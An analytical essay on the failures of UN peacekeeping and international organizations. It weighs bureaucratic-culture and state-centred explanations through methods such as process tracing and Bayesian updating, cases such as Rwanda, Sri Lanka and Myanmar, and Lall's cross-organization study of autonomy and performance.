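Yasushi Akashi's career is one of the few examples that includes a success, in Cambodia. That success suggests that his habit of avoiding force does harm only in certain settings, perhaps where one side is determined to keep attacking. This claim is more useful than simply calling the habit harmful, and it came from looking at a mission that did not fail.

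State-centred accounts have the same weakness as those that blame bureaucratic culture. Governments left the missions in Rwanda and Bosnia short of troops, but they have also done this to missions that succeeded. In Namibia in 1989, the Security Council's permanent members pressed for a smaller force to save money, and the UN cut the planned deployment from 7,500 soldiers to 4,650. Few had arrived when the ceasefire began on 1 April, and hundreds of people died in the fighting that followed. The mission recovered, and Namibia held an election and became independent within a year. If nearly every mission is short of troops, finding a shortage in every disaster does not show that shortages cause disasters.

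In the Oxford doctoral thesis *The Politics of Peace Enforcement*, Whidden (2025) makes a similar complaint about two early studies, by Laura Neack and Peter Jakobsen, of why states take part in peace operations. Both studies looked only at operations that had taken place, so they could not show whether governments had the same interests in crises where they did not intervene.

### What one disaster can establish

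A single failure can refute some claims. Barnett and Finnemore argued against theories in which an organization has no purposes of its own, and one well-documented case of officials acting on their own beliefs counts against such theories. Failures can also show that a cause is not necessary, as in the invented example, where two missions failed without a rigid culture.

Tracing events within a case provides a different kind of evidence from counting cases. A fire investigator can conclude that a blaze began at a faulty heater without surveying the houses that did not burn. Similarly, the cables between Kigali and New York show who refused the weapons raid and what reasons they gave. But the investigator already knows from other fires what faulty heaters do, while scholars know much less about how a culture of impartiality usually affects a mission.

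Collier and Mahoney value this kind of tracing but think it cannot correct selection bias, because studying unusual cases closely doesn't make them typical. They think close study of extreme cases helps scholars discover new explanations, but that applying those explanations to ordinary cases is risky. So even good evidence that impartiality contributed to the failure in Rwanda doesn't show that it usually makes missions fail.

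A scholar who draws an idea from one disaster also needs new evidence to test it. George and Bennett, in their guide to case studies, say that nobody can fairly test a theory on the facts that suggested it, but that new facts from the same case are sometimes enough. The diplomatic cables on Rwanda that became public long after Barnett and Finnemore wrote their article are an example of such facts.

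Barnett and Finnemore can also fairly reply that they offered their examples as illustrations, and claimed only that bureaucratic culture makes self-defeating behaviour more likely. But they expect most of the bad habits they describe to appear in every bureaucracy, including successful ones, so finding them in a failed mission does not test their theory. A better test would compare failed and successful missions, to see whether the habits were more severe in the failed ones and whether those missions had vaguer mandates or weaker feedback.

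Some methodologists think the rule against studying a single outcome is too strict. King and colleagues themselves allow such a study if it is part of a larger research programme that includes other outcomes. In *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, Gisselquist argues for reconsidering the rule and notes that scholars quite often admit to choosing cases for practical reasons and working out the comparison afterwards.

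Comparing too widely can also mislead. Collier and Mahoney accept that researchers may do better with a narrower set of cases if causes work differently elsewhere. For example, researchers can learn little about Rwanda from the success of a mission that patrols a ceasefire line between two states. The most useful comparison is with other missions sent to civil wars.

### Missions that succeeded in the same years

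The political scientist Lise Morjé Howard made this comparison in *UN Peacekeeping in Civil Wars* (2008). She examined ten completed missions, all complex operations in countries in, or just emerging from, civil war. The missions in Somalia, Rwanda, Angola and Bosnia failed, while those in Namibia, El Salvador, Mozambique, Eastern Slavonia (a region of Croatia) and East Timor succeeded. She judged Cambodia a mixed success.

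Howard found that missions succeeded when three conditions were met. The warring parties had to consent to the mission. The Security Council had to agree on what it wanted, but its interests had to be only moderately strong. And the field staff had to gather information about the country and change their routines to suit it, which they could do when their mission had considerable independence from headquarters. Failed missions often received orders from New York that reflected political disputes with little connection to the war.

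Her comparison is a problem for the broadest version of the culture explanation. The Mozambique mission ran from 1992 to 1994, so the same Secretariat was running it while its missions in Rwanda and Bosnia were failing. A culture shared by everyone in New York cannot by itself explain why one mission worked and the others did not. The explanation has to include something that varied between missions, such as the parties' consent or how far field staff could depart from headquarters' habits.

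Howard's account also complicates the view that missions fail because powerful governments care too little. Howard argues that these governments can care too much and interfere. Her finding about learning shows that the staff's conduct matters, but also that the staff need governments and headquarters to give them freedom to act.

Ten missions are still not many for separating the effects of three causes. King and colleagues warn that when two possible causes always appear together, no amount of detail will show which one mattered. If the failed missions tended to lack both real consent and a united Council, Howard's cases can show that the combination was harmful, but not how much each contributed to the failures.

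### What peacekeeping does on average

Statistical studies cover many more wars, including some where the UN sent nobody. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed numerous such studies in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and found a strong link between the presence of peacekeepers and lower violence. They think researchers should stop asking whether peacekeeping works and ask how, when and why it does. Sam Ratner, summarizing their review in the online magazine Inkstick, notes that violence against civilians consistently drops in conflicts where peacekeepers intervene, often by a lot.

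This link could be misleading, because the UN does not choose its missions at random. Peacekeepers will look more effective than they are if the UN sends them to the easiest wars, and less effective if it sends them to the hardest. The evidence on which it does is mixed. According to Whidden's summary of two studies, Michael Gilligan and Stephen Stedman found that the UN was more likely to send peacekeepers to wars with higher death tolls, while Virginia Page Fortna found no such pattern. Both studies found that the UN avoids countries with strong armies.

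The average result makes it hard to believe that the UN's habits usually ruin its missions. Rwanda and Srebrenica look more like exceptions, and a theory of these failures should explain what made them exceptional. But the average can't show how much of the blame belongs to officials and how much to governments, because a deployed mission depends on both. It also can't show whether missions with a different culture would have done even better.

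### When the Council acts on atrocities

Many of the worst failures, however, were decisions not to send anyone or not to use force, which a study of missions can easily leave out. Kyle Beardsley and Holger Schmidt studied how strongly the UN responded to international crises between 1945 and 2002. Whidden reports that they found a crisis's severity and its risk of escalating explained the response better than the interests of the permanent five did. This counts against the idea that the UN only does what its most powerful members want. But they studied crises between states, and many massacres happen within a single state.

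Whidden studied atrocities directly and found at least 223 cases from January 2006 to December 2025 in which a government or an organized armed group killed more than 100 unarmed civilians. The Security Council authorized new coercive measures (sanctions or military force) in only eight: Sudan, Côte d'Ivoire, Libya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali, the Central African Republic, South Sudan and Haiti. Since Libya in 2011, it has not authorized such measures against a government clearly identified as the main perpetrator.

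Whidden's explanation divides the conditions by how much they matter.

| Role | Conditions |
|---|---|
| **Rules action out** | The crisis is not on the Council's agenda. The perpetrator is one of the permanent five. For military action against a state, the perpetrator is a great power or has nuclear weapons |
| **Almost always required** | Large-scale violence against civilians during an armed conflict. UN officials or investigators describe it as actual or possible atrocity crimes. The perpetrator has no ally among the permanent five. The Council agrees that there is a threat to international peace |
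| **Also required for military action** | A regional organization requests or endorses it. The Council agrees that peaceful means have failed. If the perpetrators are rebels or gangs, the country's government consents |
| **Makes action more likely** | The Secretary-General asks for it. Troops are ready to deploy. Governments take seriously the Responsibility to Protect, their 2005 commitment to act when a state fails to protect its people from atrocities |

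An alliance with a permanent member almost always blocks action. China, Russia and the United States shield governments they have close political, economic or military ties with. They dispute that the violence amounts to atrocity crimes, or argue that diplomacy needs more time. Whidden counts 43 occasions between 2011 and 2025 when at least one of the three cast a veto, 38 of which concerned atrocities directly or indirectly. This is strong evidence for the state-centred explanation, and it does not come only from famous disasters.

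But officials also matter, because in most cases the Council does not act until senior UN officials or a UN investigation have described the violence as atrocity crimes. Officials who avoid that term can therefore help prevent a response, even if no government has told them to keep quiet. They have more influence when they describe a crisis than when they recommend a policy, since a request from the Secretary-General for intervention helps but is not required. This fits Barnett and Finnemore's argument that much of a secretariat's power lies in saying what kind of problem the world faces.

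To test the explanation, Whidden first excluded cases in which action was impossible. That left 94 cases of inaction, each covering one country in one year. She then compared three interventions, in Côte d'Ivoire, Libya and Sudan, with three cases in which the Council did not intervene: Syria from 2011, Myanmar in 2017 and Kenya in 2008. Inaction by the Council is not always a failure, as in Kenya, where international mediation worked.

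The evidence is better on the role of governments than on the role of officials. In both Syria and Myanmar, UN officials warned of atrocities and the Council still did nothing, so warnings alone were not enough. But these two cases cannot show what happens when officials stay silent. Although UN warnings came before all three interventions, this does not show that intervention requires a warning, because officials may issue warnings in nearly every serious crisis. It would help to know how many of the 94 cases of inaction had no such warning.

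Syria and Myanmar each lacked two of the required conditions. Both governments had protectors among the Security Council's permanent members, and neither the Arab League nor the Association of Southeast Asian Nations asked for coercive action. The two cases therefore cannot show whether a regional request would have changed Russia's or China's position. Whidden also developed the explanation from cases, so crises after 2025 will be a fairer test of it.

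The study measures what the Council authorized, which may differ from what happened. Sudan counts as one of the eight interventions because the Council voted in 2006 to send UN peacekeepers to Darfur, but Sudan's government refused to let them in, and that mission never deployed there.

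## Whether either explanation could be proved wrong

New cases can test an explanation only if some possible result would count against it. The culture explanation has trouble meeting this condition because its five mechanisms include opposites.

A researcher who starts from a failure and looks for bureaucratic pathology will nearly always find some, because the categories cover opposite behaviors. Clinging to rules counts as the irrationality of rationalization, and bending them counts as the normalization of deviance. A shared outlook can be attributed to insulation, and a divided one to cultural contestation. Almost any organization follows some rules and bends others, and its staff agree on some things and disagree on others.

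Barnett and Finnemore use the UN refugee agency's repatriations as an example of both normalized deviance and cultural contestation. They describe a clash between the agency's Protection Division, which saw itself as the refugees' lawyer, and its regional bureaus, which were willing to risk a return if it might help a peace agreement or satisfy member states. If the Protection Division had always won, and refugees had stayed in camps long after it was safe to go home, that could have counted as worship of rules. The rival explanation also predicts that the agency would try to satisfy member states.

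The cultural explanation is even harder to prove wrong because it defines pathology as failure caused by culture. A failure with any other cause falls outside the theory, so it is not counted as evidence against it.

State-centred accounts have the same fault when scholars infer what governments wanted from the outcome instead of from records made at the time. If officials defy a powerful government and keep their jobs, a scholar can conclude that the government didn't much mind, so nothing officials do could show that they acted independently.

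### A tendency can still be tested

Barnett and Finnemore defend their explanation as constitutive, meaning that it describes what a bureaucracy is made of and how this makes certain behaviour possible. Such an explanation yields tendencies rather than laws.

One well-run bureaucracy would not refute Barnett and Finnemore, just as one healthy smoker does not refute the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. But the claim about smoking would be false if smokers and non-smokers got lung cancer at the same rate, and Barnett and Finnemore give no comparable rates for bureaucracies. Showing how a bureaucracy could come to ignore a massacre also does not show that a particular one did so for that reason.

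The bureaucratic culture explanation comes closest to being testable in its claim that three conditions make pathology worse: a vague mission, weak feedback and strong professionalism. A researcher could rate organizations on these conditions before finding out how well they performed, and decide in advance which symptoms to expect. An office full of economists should become insulated, while an organization with different professions in separate departments should have clashes between them. If these symptoms were just as common in organizations without the conditions, that would be evidence against the theory.

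### What each explanation predicts

Single cases can also help if the two explanations predict different things about them.

| Question | If bureaucratic culture was the main cause | If member states were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Who withheld information?** | Officials withheld it, even from governments that asked for it | Officials passed it on, and governments ignored it or kept it to themselves |
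| **How did staff respond to wider mandates?** | They resisted them or used them narrowly | They asked for them and used them |
| **What happened when pressure from states changed?** | Staff carried on as before for some time | Staff soon changed their behaviour |
| **Did different offices under the same states behave alike?** | They differed according to their training and routines | They behaved alike, or differed only as far as states treated them differently |

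Each prediction has a weak point. Officials may withhold a warning because they expect governments not to want it, so withholding is weaker evidence for culture than it seems. Two offices of one organization may also depend on governments for different things, such as money for one and visas for the other.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists who trace events within a case distinguish tests by what passing and failing would prove. An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. For example, a murder suspect who was in another country at the time is innocent, but a suspect who was in town may or may not be guilty. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing one does little to refute it. Finding the suspect over the body with the weapon is strong evidence of guilt, but most murderers are never found like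 that.

Some invented probabilities show the difference. In both rows, the explanation starts at 50 percent.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hoop** | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| **Smoking gun** | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

A hoop test for the culture explanation is whether officials had a better option that needed no government's permission. In Rwanda they could have told the Security Council about the January warning, so the explanation passes. The equivalent test for the state-centred explanation is whether governments controlled something the mission needed.

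Smoking-gun evidence for either explanation is rarer. In Bosnia in June 1995, officials tried to restrict a stronger force that governments had just offered, which is close to a smoking gun for the culture explanation. The state-centred explanation has a similar case in Rwanda, where battalions that the Secretariat had requested and the Council had approved never arrived.

### A worked example

Most evidence is less decisive, so researchers need to combine several weaker clues. They can do this with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of an explanation by how much more likely each piece of evidence is under that explanation than under its rival.

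Suppose a researcher starts with even odds between culture and states, then discovers that officials withheld warnings. She puts the probability of this at 0.8 if culture was the main cause and 0.4 if states were. The evidence is twice as likely under culture, so the odds become 2 to 1 in its favour, or 67 percent. She then learns that the Council later received full information and still did nothing. She gives this a probability of 0.3 under culture and 0.9 under states, which divides the odds by three:

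1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.4) × (0.3 ÷ 0.9) = 2/3

Odds of 2 to 3 give the bureaucratic culture explanation a probability of 40 percent. The withheld warnings still support it, but the Council's inaction is stronger evidence that member states were to blame.

All of these numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If officials who serve unwilling governments usually keep quiet, the 0.4 might need to be 0.7, and the probability of the cultural explanation would end at 28 percent. The multiplication also assumes that the two discoveries are independent. If officials kept quiet because the Council had ignored them before, the researcher would be counting some of the evidence twice.

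The calculation also allows for only one cause, though culture and states may have worked together. Suppose the researcher adds a third explanation, in which both were at fault, and gives it the probabilities 0.8 and 0.9. If all three start at one third, the joint explanation ends at 55 percent, states alone at 27 percent and culture alone at 18 percent. This overstates the case for the joint explanation, because the researcher has given it the more favourable number from each rival. The advantage is justified only if the joint explanation also makes a prediction that could prove false, for example that better conduct by either side would have made the failure less severe.

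### Sri Lanka in 2009

The UN's conduct at the end of Sri Lanka's civil war is a good case for these tests because internal reviewers could read what officials wrote to one another. *Report of the Secretary-General's Internal Review Panel on United Nations Action* (Petrie, 2012) drew on about 7,000 documents, including emails and meeting minutes. The United Nations (2012) published it with some passages blacked out.

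By early 2009 the Sri Lankan army had driven the separatist Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (the Tamil Tigers) into a shrinking part of the Wanni region in the north. More than 300,000 civilians were there with them. The Tigers shot people who tried to escape, and the army shelled the "no-fire zones" where it had told civilians to shelter. An earlier UN panel cited credible estimates of up to 40,000 civilian deaths, while some government sources put the number well below 10,000.

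In February, UN staff in the capital, Colombo, began counting casualties. They accepted a death or injury only when three independent sources had confirmed it, and they attributed a large majority to government fire. Senior UN officials kept much of this from governments. On 27 February the UN's humanitarian chief told the Security Council that at least dozens of people were dying every day, but gave neither the count nor the main cause. On 9 March officials told diplomats in Colombo about 2,683 documented deaths, again without saying that the army had reportedly caused most of them.

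Officials later said that they could not verify the information. But the UN publicly accused the Tigers of crimes using information it had checked in the same way, so doubts about the data cannot have been the whole reason. Officials also feared that they would lose access to people who needed aid if they voiced criticism. They still held this view when the UN had almost no access to the Wanni left, which looks like the persistence that the culture explanation predicts. In their defence, they were also trying to reach people who had escaped and to negotiate a pause in the fighting.

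By early February a small group of elected Council members was pressing for a formal meeting. Some members complained that the Secretariat told them almost nothing about violations of international law, and they had begun to rely on reports from campaign groups. Because some governments wanted more information, it is harder to argue that officials were only giving governments what they wanted, although other Council members were reluctant to discuss Sri Lanka at all.

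### Different offices under the same governments

The clearest disagreement among officials came in March. The UN human rights office in Geneva drafted a statement that gave casualty figures and warned of possible war crimes by both sides. The Secretary-General's chief of staff, the humanitarian chief and the UN's most senior official in Sri Lanka all asked the office to remove or soften these points. The chief of staff pleaded for "some dilution of tone and rigour". The UN's political department supported the statement. One of its staff had said a month earlier that "we would be complicit if we do not act" on the figures. The human rights office published the statement on 14 March without substantive changes. Sri Lanka's government then used the other officials' doubts to discredit the statement.

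All these offices served the same member states, so a general instruction from governments cannot explain why the offices disagreed. Barnett and Finnemore could call the disagreement cultural contestation, but that label would fit any disagreement. It would be easier to prove wrong a prediction that offices that deliver aid will be cautious and offices that monitor abuses will speak out.

That prediction mostly holds, but a material explanation fits just as well. The human rights office had no field operation in Sri Lanka to lose, whereas the aid agencies needed visas and permission to travel. For years the government had used visas to punish critical staff, and it had expelled or threatened to expel several senior UN representatives. This was pressure from a member state, though not from one of the powerful states that most state-centred accounts blame. Many working-level staff and some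 diplomats also suspected that UN agencies stayed involved in military-run internment camps partly to obtain postwar aid money, a motive that would count as bureaucratic politics.

The International Committee of the Red Cross chose to stay in the Wanni when the UN left, which suggests that UN staff had some choice. In September 2008 the government said it could no longer guarantee the safety of UN staff there, and the UN withdrew its international staff within three weeks. According to the United Nations report, nobody at the UN seems to have questioned the logic of leaving because of a warning from the government whose forces posed the main threat.

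Officials were also slow to use powers they already had. In mid-2009 the UN's lawyers advised the Secretary-General that he could set up a commission of inquiry on his own authority. TamilNet's *Blacked-out Portions of Charles Petrie’s Report* (2015), an unofficial version of the missing passages, describes a meeting in July where many senior officials hesitated to set one up without support from Sri Lanka's government or other member states. The Secretary-General gave the government time to investigate its own conduct, and appointed a panel of experts almost a year later. If the passages are genuine, they show officials hesitating because of what governments might think, which fits the shared-cause position better than either rival.

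### What member states did with the information

No UN body in which governments decide held a formal meeting on Sri Lanka during the final stages of the war. The Council held only informal talks, without minutes, which Sri Lanka's ambassador attended. It did not meet formally partly because officials had told its members too little. But after 14 March anyone could read that more than 2,800 civilians had reportedly died in seven weeks, and the Council still did not put the war on its agenda. This case therefore has evidence similar to both pieces in the worked example. Officials withheld what they knew, and governments that had learned much of it anyway did very little.

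The Human Rights Council in Geneva provides a further check. Supporters of a special session needed 16 members and did not find them until 19 May, the day the government declared victory. The session then adopted a slightly altered version of Sri Lanka's own draft, which praised the government. In March 2012 the Council adopted a resolution calling for accountability. Petrie's panel partly credited this change to new reports and a British television documentary, and noted that the UN had long had access to much of the information in the film. Fuller UN reporting might therefore have moved some governments earlier. But governments risk less by criticizing a war that has ended than by trying to stop one.

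The panel's conclusions, which Sri Lanka Brief's *UN Internal Review* reprints, give some support to each explanation. The panel blamed "an institutional culture of trade-offs", in which officials treated speaking out and delivering aid as alternatives when the UN could have done both. It found that headquarters had told member states what it thought they wanted to hear. But it wrote that, "above all", UN action had lacked political support from member states.

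How widely officials shared the culture is less certain. The published report says that "some senior staff" in Colombo did not see preventing the killing of civilians as their responsibility. Sri Lanka Brief's *Decision-making across the UN was dominated by a culture of trade-offs* reproduces a summary, apparently from an earlier draft, that says "many" instead. The difference matters because a belief held by only a few people would be weak evidence of an organization's culture.

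### Myanmar and the meaning of a repeated failure

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. The UN asked Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala, to review its work in the country from 2010 to 2018. Human Rights Watch (2020) quotes a passage saying that systemic problems "appear to have been repeated in Myanmar" despite the lessons of Sri Lanka. The UN had adopted an initiative called Human Rights up Front in 2014 to prevent this. In Human Rights Watch's view, the two reviews describe the same tensions, in which the UN had failed to make human rights part of all its work and had put access and dialogue ahead of accountability.

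This recurrence counts against blaming a few cautious individuals in 2009, since the same approach reappeared in another country years later, after a reform meant to prevent it. It also resembles the persistence that the culture explanation predicts. But the reform changed what headquarters told its staff, not the governments around them. UN agencies still needed the host government's permission to work, and the Security Council was unwilling to act on Myanmar, as it had been on Sri Lanka. Whidden's study of the case found that UN warnings did not overcome that unwillingness. Staff facing the same pressures might have made the same choices whatever their culture.

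At least one member state shared the officials' preference for dialogue. Human Rights Watch complained in 2020 that a draft resolution from China would entrench the same approach. A government that promotes dialogue over accountability in a resolution is unlikely to object when UN staff do the same.

Rosenthal's review is also a weaker source than Petrie's. ARTICLE 19 (2019), a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, objected that one person had carried it out, without visiting the field, and that its terms excluded individual accountability. An inquiry that may not hold individuals accountable is likely to blame the system, so that finding is weak evidence about whether particular officials could have acted differently.

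A better test than either country would be a crisis in which the Security Council was united and no powerful state protected the host government. If UN officials still didn't name the perpetrator in their briefings, it would be hard to blame member states. If they named the perpetrator at once, their silence in Sri Lanka would look much more like a response to member states.

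## Whether organizations perform better when states control them less

A single crisis provides limited evidence, but Ranjit Lall compared more than fifty organizations to see whether those that governments control less perform better or worse. Looser control should worsen performance if officials cause most failures, and improve it if governments do.

Lall counts two very different groups of scholars among the "rogue-agency" theorists he argues against. One is Barnett and Finnemore. The other is public choice economists, including Roland Vaubel and Axel Dreher, who explain what officials do by their self-interest. These economists argue that governments cannot watch a secretariat closely or write rules for every situation, so its staff can pursue bigger budgets and more influence at the members' expense.

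According to Lall, public-choice scholars have mostly studied the IMF, and research on one organization cannot show whether independent organizations do worse than closely supervised ones. He finds it plausible that officials want larger secretariats than governments do. But a growing staff does not prove waste, because an organization that does well may also be given more work. Vaubel himself has described international officials as "highly motivated and dedicated to their cause".

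### Is the label fair to Barnett and Finnemore?

Lall has some grounds for including them, since they argue that independence from governments lets bad habits develop. He objects that they do not explain why only some secretariats get that far, and that governments would have little reason to delegate anything if such behaviour were inevitable.

"Rogue" suggests disobedience, but many of the officials Barnett and Finnemore describe fail by following the rules too faithfully. Their theory supports the prediction that independence does most harm where the mission is vague and staff rarely find out whether their work has succeeded. They never called failure inevitable or claimed that independent organizations do worse on average. Evidence that independence usually helps would therefore be a serious problem for Vaubel and Dreher, and a smaller one for Barnett and Finnemore.

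### Why governments turn against their own creation

Lall thinks governments want different things before and after they found an organization. Suppose ten governments set up a food agency. It can feed a million people if it buys the cheapest grain available, but only 700,000 if it has to buy from one member's farmers. At the founding, nobody knows whose farmers will have a surplus, so all ten governments prefer the cheapest grain. Five years later, one of them has a surplus and an election coming, and it wants the agency to buy from its own farmers.

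*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) uses the term "Jekyll and Hyde problem" for states' temptation to interfere with organizations they have agreed to leave independent. A similar problem arises in monetary policy, where a government that has promised low inflation may be tempted to break the promise before an election. Many countries therefore give control of interest rates to an independent central bank protected by national law. No comparable authority protects an international secretariat. Its founders also misjudge how much independence they can tolerate, because they cannot foresee which of its decisions will hurt them. Changing the charter usually takes a large majority, and governments often find it easier to ignore the charter than to change it.

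Officials, by contrast, have good reasons to want their organization to succeed. Many take these jobs because they believe in the work. Even selfish officials may serve the mission, because donors give more to organizations that seem effective.

If this is right, performance should depend heavily on an organization's independence in practice and little on its independence on paper. Lall traces independence in practice to two sources. One is partners, such as charities and companies, that can lobby governments on an organization's behalf or give it money. The other is work that governments find hard to follow from a distance, such as running field operations or designing complicated programmes. Lall sees officials' superior knowledge as protection against meddling, whereas public-choice economists see it as an opportunity for waste.

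### Fifty-three organizations and five sets of ratings

To test this, Lall needed measures of performance and independence. For performance, he used evaluations of 53 organizations by the aid ministries or agencies of Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. Most of these evaluations scored organizations on results, costs and management, and he combined each government's scores into one index.

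For independence, he surveyed the heads of all 53 organizations between September 2013 and January 2015 and studied their accounts. His index of actual autonomy adds up six indicators, each worth up to one point:

- whether the staff propose new policies
- whether the staff draft the annual budget
- whether the staff prepare the governing body's agenda
- whether the governing body usually decides by majority vote, which deprives single states of a veto
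- what share of contributions comes from sources other than states
- what share of total income the organization earns itself, for example from investments or fees

He then used charters and rules of procedure to build an index of formal autonomy on the same six points. The correlation between the two indexes was only 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match, so formal rules accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in actual autonomy.

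The table shows how much an organization's rating rose with each additional point of autonomy, after Lall allowed for its age, its staff size and whether it had offices abroad. The first five rows use different scales, so their figures cannot be compared directly.

| Ratings by | Organizations rated | Change per point of actual autonomy | Change per point of formal autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 41 | +1.07 | +0.14 |
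| Australia | 41 | +1.21 | +0.17 |
| Netherlands | 31 | +0.56 | −0.04 |
| Sweden | 23 | +0.69 | +0.03 |
| Denmark | 17 | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| Average of all five, from 0 to 1 | 53 | +0.11 | +0.02 |

Every result for actual autonomy except Denmark's is significant at the 1 percent level, meaning chance alone would produce a relationship that strong less than once in a hundred tries. None of the results for formal autonomy is significant. Lall also split four of the indexes into their 18 component scores. Organizations with more actual autonomy tended to score better on all 18, and the relationship was significant at the 5 percent level for 16 of them.

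The last row means that an organization with one more point of autonomy scored higher by about a tenth of the full scale. That is a substantial difference, but autonomy and the other factors together explained only 22 percent of the variance in average ratings.

### Two food agencies in Rome

Lall also compared two UN bodies that work on hunger, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP). Both are based in Rome and have almost every state as a member, and each had about 4,000 staff at the time. In the British and Australian ratings, which together covered fifty organizations, the WFP came eighth and the FAO fifth from last.

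Under the FAO's constitution, the director-general is supposed to propose policies and draft the budget, but in practice committees of government delegates do both. The FAO's governing bodies almost always decide by consensus, even though the constitution provides for majority votes. Big food exporters, above all the United States, worried that the FAO would reduce their sales or lower prices, and blocked a plan for a world food reserve in 1946. From 1980, when developing countries were demanding more aid, rich members delayed or withheld payments and sometimes threatened to leave.

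At the World Food Programme (WFP), staff write nearly all the proposals and governments usually approve them. During the Cold War, the WFP sent food to Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite informal objections from the United States. It later bought more and more of its food in or near the countries that needed it, against the wishes of donors who wanted to unload their own surpluses. Lall credits the WFP's partners, including about 1,250 charities and other non-governmental groups, with defending it. Pressure from CARE and Save the Children helped change the American position on local buying.

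The comparison of the FAO and the WFP shows in detail how governments can stop an organization from doing its job, but it is weaker evidence that autonomy explains the gap in performance. The WFP's food deliveries are easy to count, while the FAO mostly collects data, gives advice and writes voluntary guidelines, so it would struggle to show results under any management. Lall points out that administration took about a fifth of the FAO's spending and only 7 percent of the WFP's. But the WFP ships millions of tons of food, which makes its total budget huge and the administrative share of it smaller.

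The two bodies were also more alike in some respects than one would expect from the argument. The FAO got 12 percent of its contributions from sources other than states, and the WFP 15 percent. The WFP's board usually decides by consensus too, although it votes on some sensitive matters. The two differ most clearly in who writes the proposals.

Staff may also be partly to blame for the FAO's isolation. Lall reports that it had a "bad name" among potential partners because they thought it guarded its territory. If partners protect an organization from government interference, officials who drive partners away help cause the interference that those officials later complain about.

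### What the 2023 book adds

The book covers 54 organizations and ratings from 2008 to 2018. It adds a sixth set of evaluations, by a network of 18 donor countries called MOPAN, and a seventh indicator of autonomy, which is whether members have equal votes. The main result holds. An organization in the middle of the ratings that gains a typical amount of actual autonomy (one standard deviation) would be expected to rise above 74 percent of the ratings. The same increase in formal autonomy would take it above only 52 percent.

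The correlation between formal and actual autonomy fell from 0.35 to essentially zero (−0.05). Such a large change in nearly the same group of organizations suggests that the measure depends a good deal on how a researcher reads the rules. In the 2017 article, Lall wrote that the WFP's founders gave it extensive autonomy, but in the book he writes that it had to overcome "stringent formal constraints".

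In practice, governments sometimes have more control than the formal rules give them and sometimes less. In almost half of the organizations, at least one governing body had a formal rule of majority voting but worked by consensus, which gives every state a veto. Yet staff generally had more control over agendas and budgets than the rules gave them. They prepared the governing body's agenda in about 90 percent of cases, while the rules required it in only 55 percent. The organizations where staff gained power this way got better ratings, which public-choice economists would not expect, although they would expect officials to accumulate power.

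Lall also added the International Fund for Agricultural Development to the food comparison and examined four health bodies, drawing on more than 140 interviews for the case studies. He found that the World Health Organization and UNAIDS lost autonomy and effectiveness over time, while Gavi, which finances vaccines, and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, gained both.

In a review of Ranjit Lall's *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), Vabulas (2023) welcomes the book's reminder that many international institutions have succeeded. Lall's data include good, bad and middling organizations, which is an advantage over research that starts from disasters.

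### Can donors judge the organizations they pay for?

Governments supplied the ratings and might have given high marks to organizations that serve their interests. Lall replies that the raters mostly agreed with one another and their ratings matched surveys of people in developing countries reasonably well. He adds that biased governments would favour organizations they control, which would make autonomous ones look worse than they are.

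The raters' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they shared sources. Denmark and the Netherlands both drew on the British evaluation, and most of the governments used MOPAN's surveys, which Lall also used to check for bias.

His point about control also has an exception. Development banks earn much of their own income, which raises their autonomy score, but in several of them rich donors hold the most votes. Donors could favour these banks because they control them, and this bias would make autonomy look more beneficial than it is. The index may also miss informal influence. Stone's account of the IMF suggests that staff can draft every proposal while a powerful member steers them through a back channel.

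The ratings create a problem for Barnett and Finnemore, who use the World Bank, the IMF and the UN refugee agency as examples of pathology. The World Bank was rated highest, and the other two were in the upper half. Perhaps the habits Barnett and Finnemore described did less damage overall than their examples suggest, or perhaps donors did not look for that kind of damage. If officials sent a refugee home too early, for example, that would hardly affect a score for financial management.

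In a review essay on the book, the political scientist Edward Mansfield raises the related concern that organizations that perform well can still have harmful and unexpected side effects. He also asks why supporters so often stand by organizations that perform badly. One answer, based on Lall's theory, is that an organization that fails at its public mission may still be useful to the governments that have captured it.

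### Does autonomy improve performance, or reward it?

Governments may leave an organization alone because it is doing well. Lall expects this to happen, and in the book he uses a standard statistical method to try to separate this effect from the effect of autonomy on performance. He predicts each organization's autonomy from its partnerships, its tasks and other traits, then checks whether the predicted autonomy goes with better ratings. It does in six of seven tests. The effect of performance on autonomy is positive in 19 of 21 tests but statistically significant in only eight. Still, Lall estimates that a typical improvement in performance goes with a large increase in autonomy.

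The method works only if partnerships and tasks affect performance solely through autonomy, which is hard to believe. Partners who hand out food improve an agency's results directly. Delivering vaccines produces results that donors can count, whoever controls the agency. Lall got similar results when he left out partnerships, but it is still doubtful that tasks affect performance only through autonomy.

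The 2017 article has a similar weakness. Lall predicted autonomy partly from the share of senior managers with graduate training in their field, but well-trained managers may do better work however autonomous their organization is. He warns that nobody can verify the assumption that training affects performance only through autonomy.

Tracking the same organizations over time would be more convincing, but their autonomy barely changed during the years the ratings cover, so Lall mostly compares different organizations with one another. Any lasting trait of an organization could then explain both its independence and its success. One such trait is bureaucratic culture, which he leaves out because it is hard to measure objectively. A good culture might help a secretariat attract partners, earn governments' trust and do good work. If so, part of the apparent benefit of autonomy comes from culture.

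Among these organizations, the more independent ones usually have better ratings, and their independence probably contributes to those ratings. Lall made a stronger claim than the statistics support when the University of Oxford announced the book, saying that institutions can be sure to work only if powerful members are kept from capturing them.

### Independent of governments, but not of everyone

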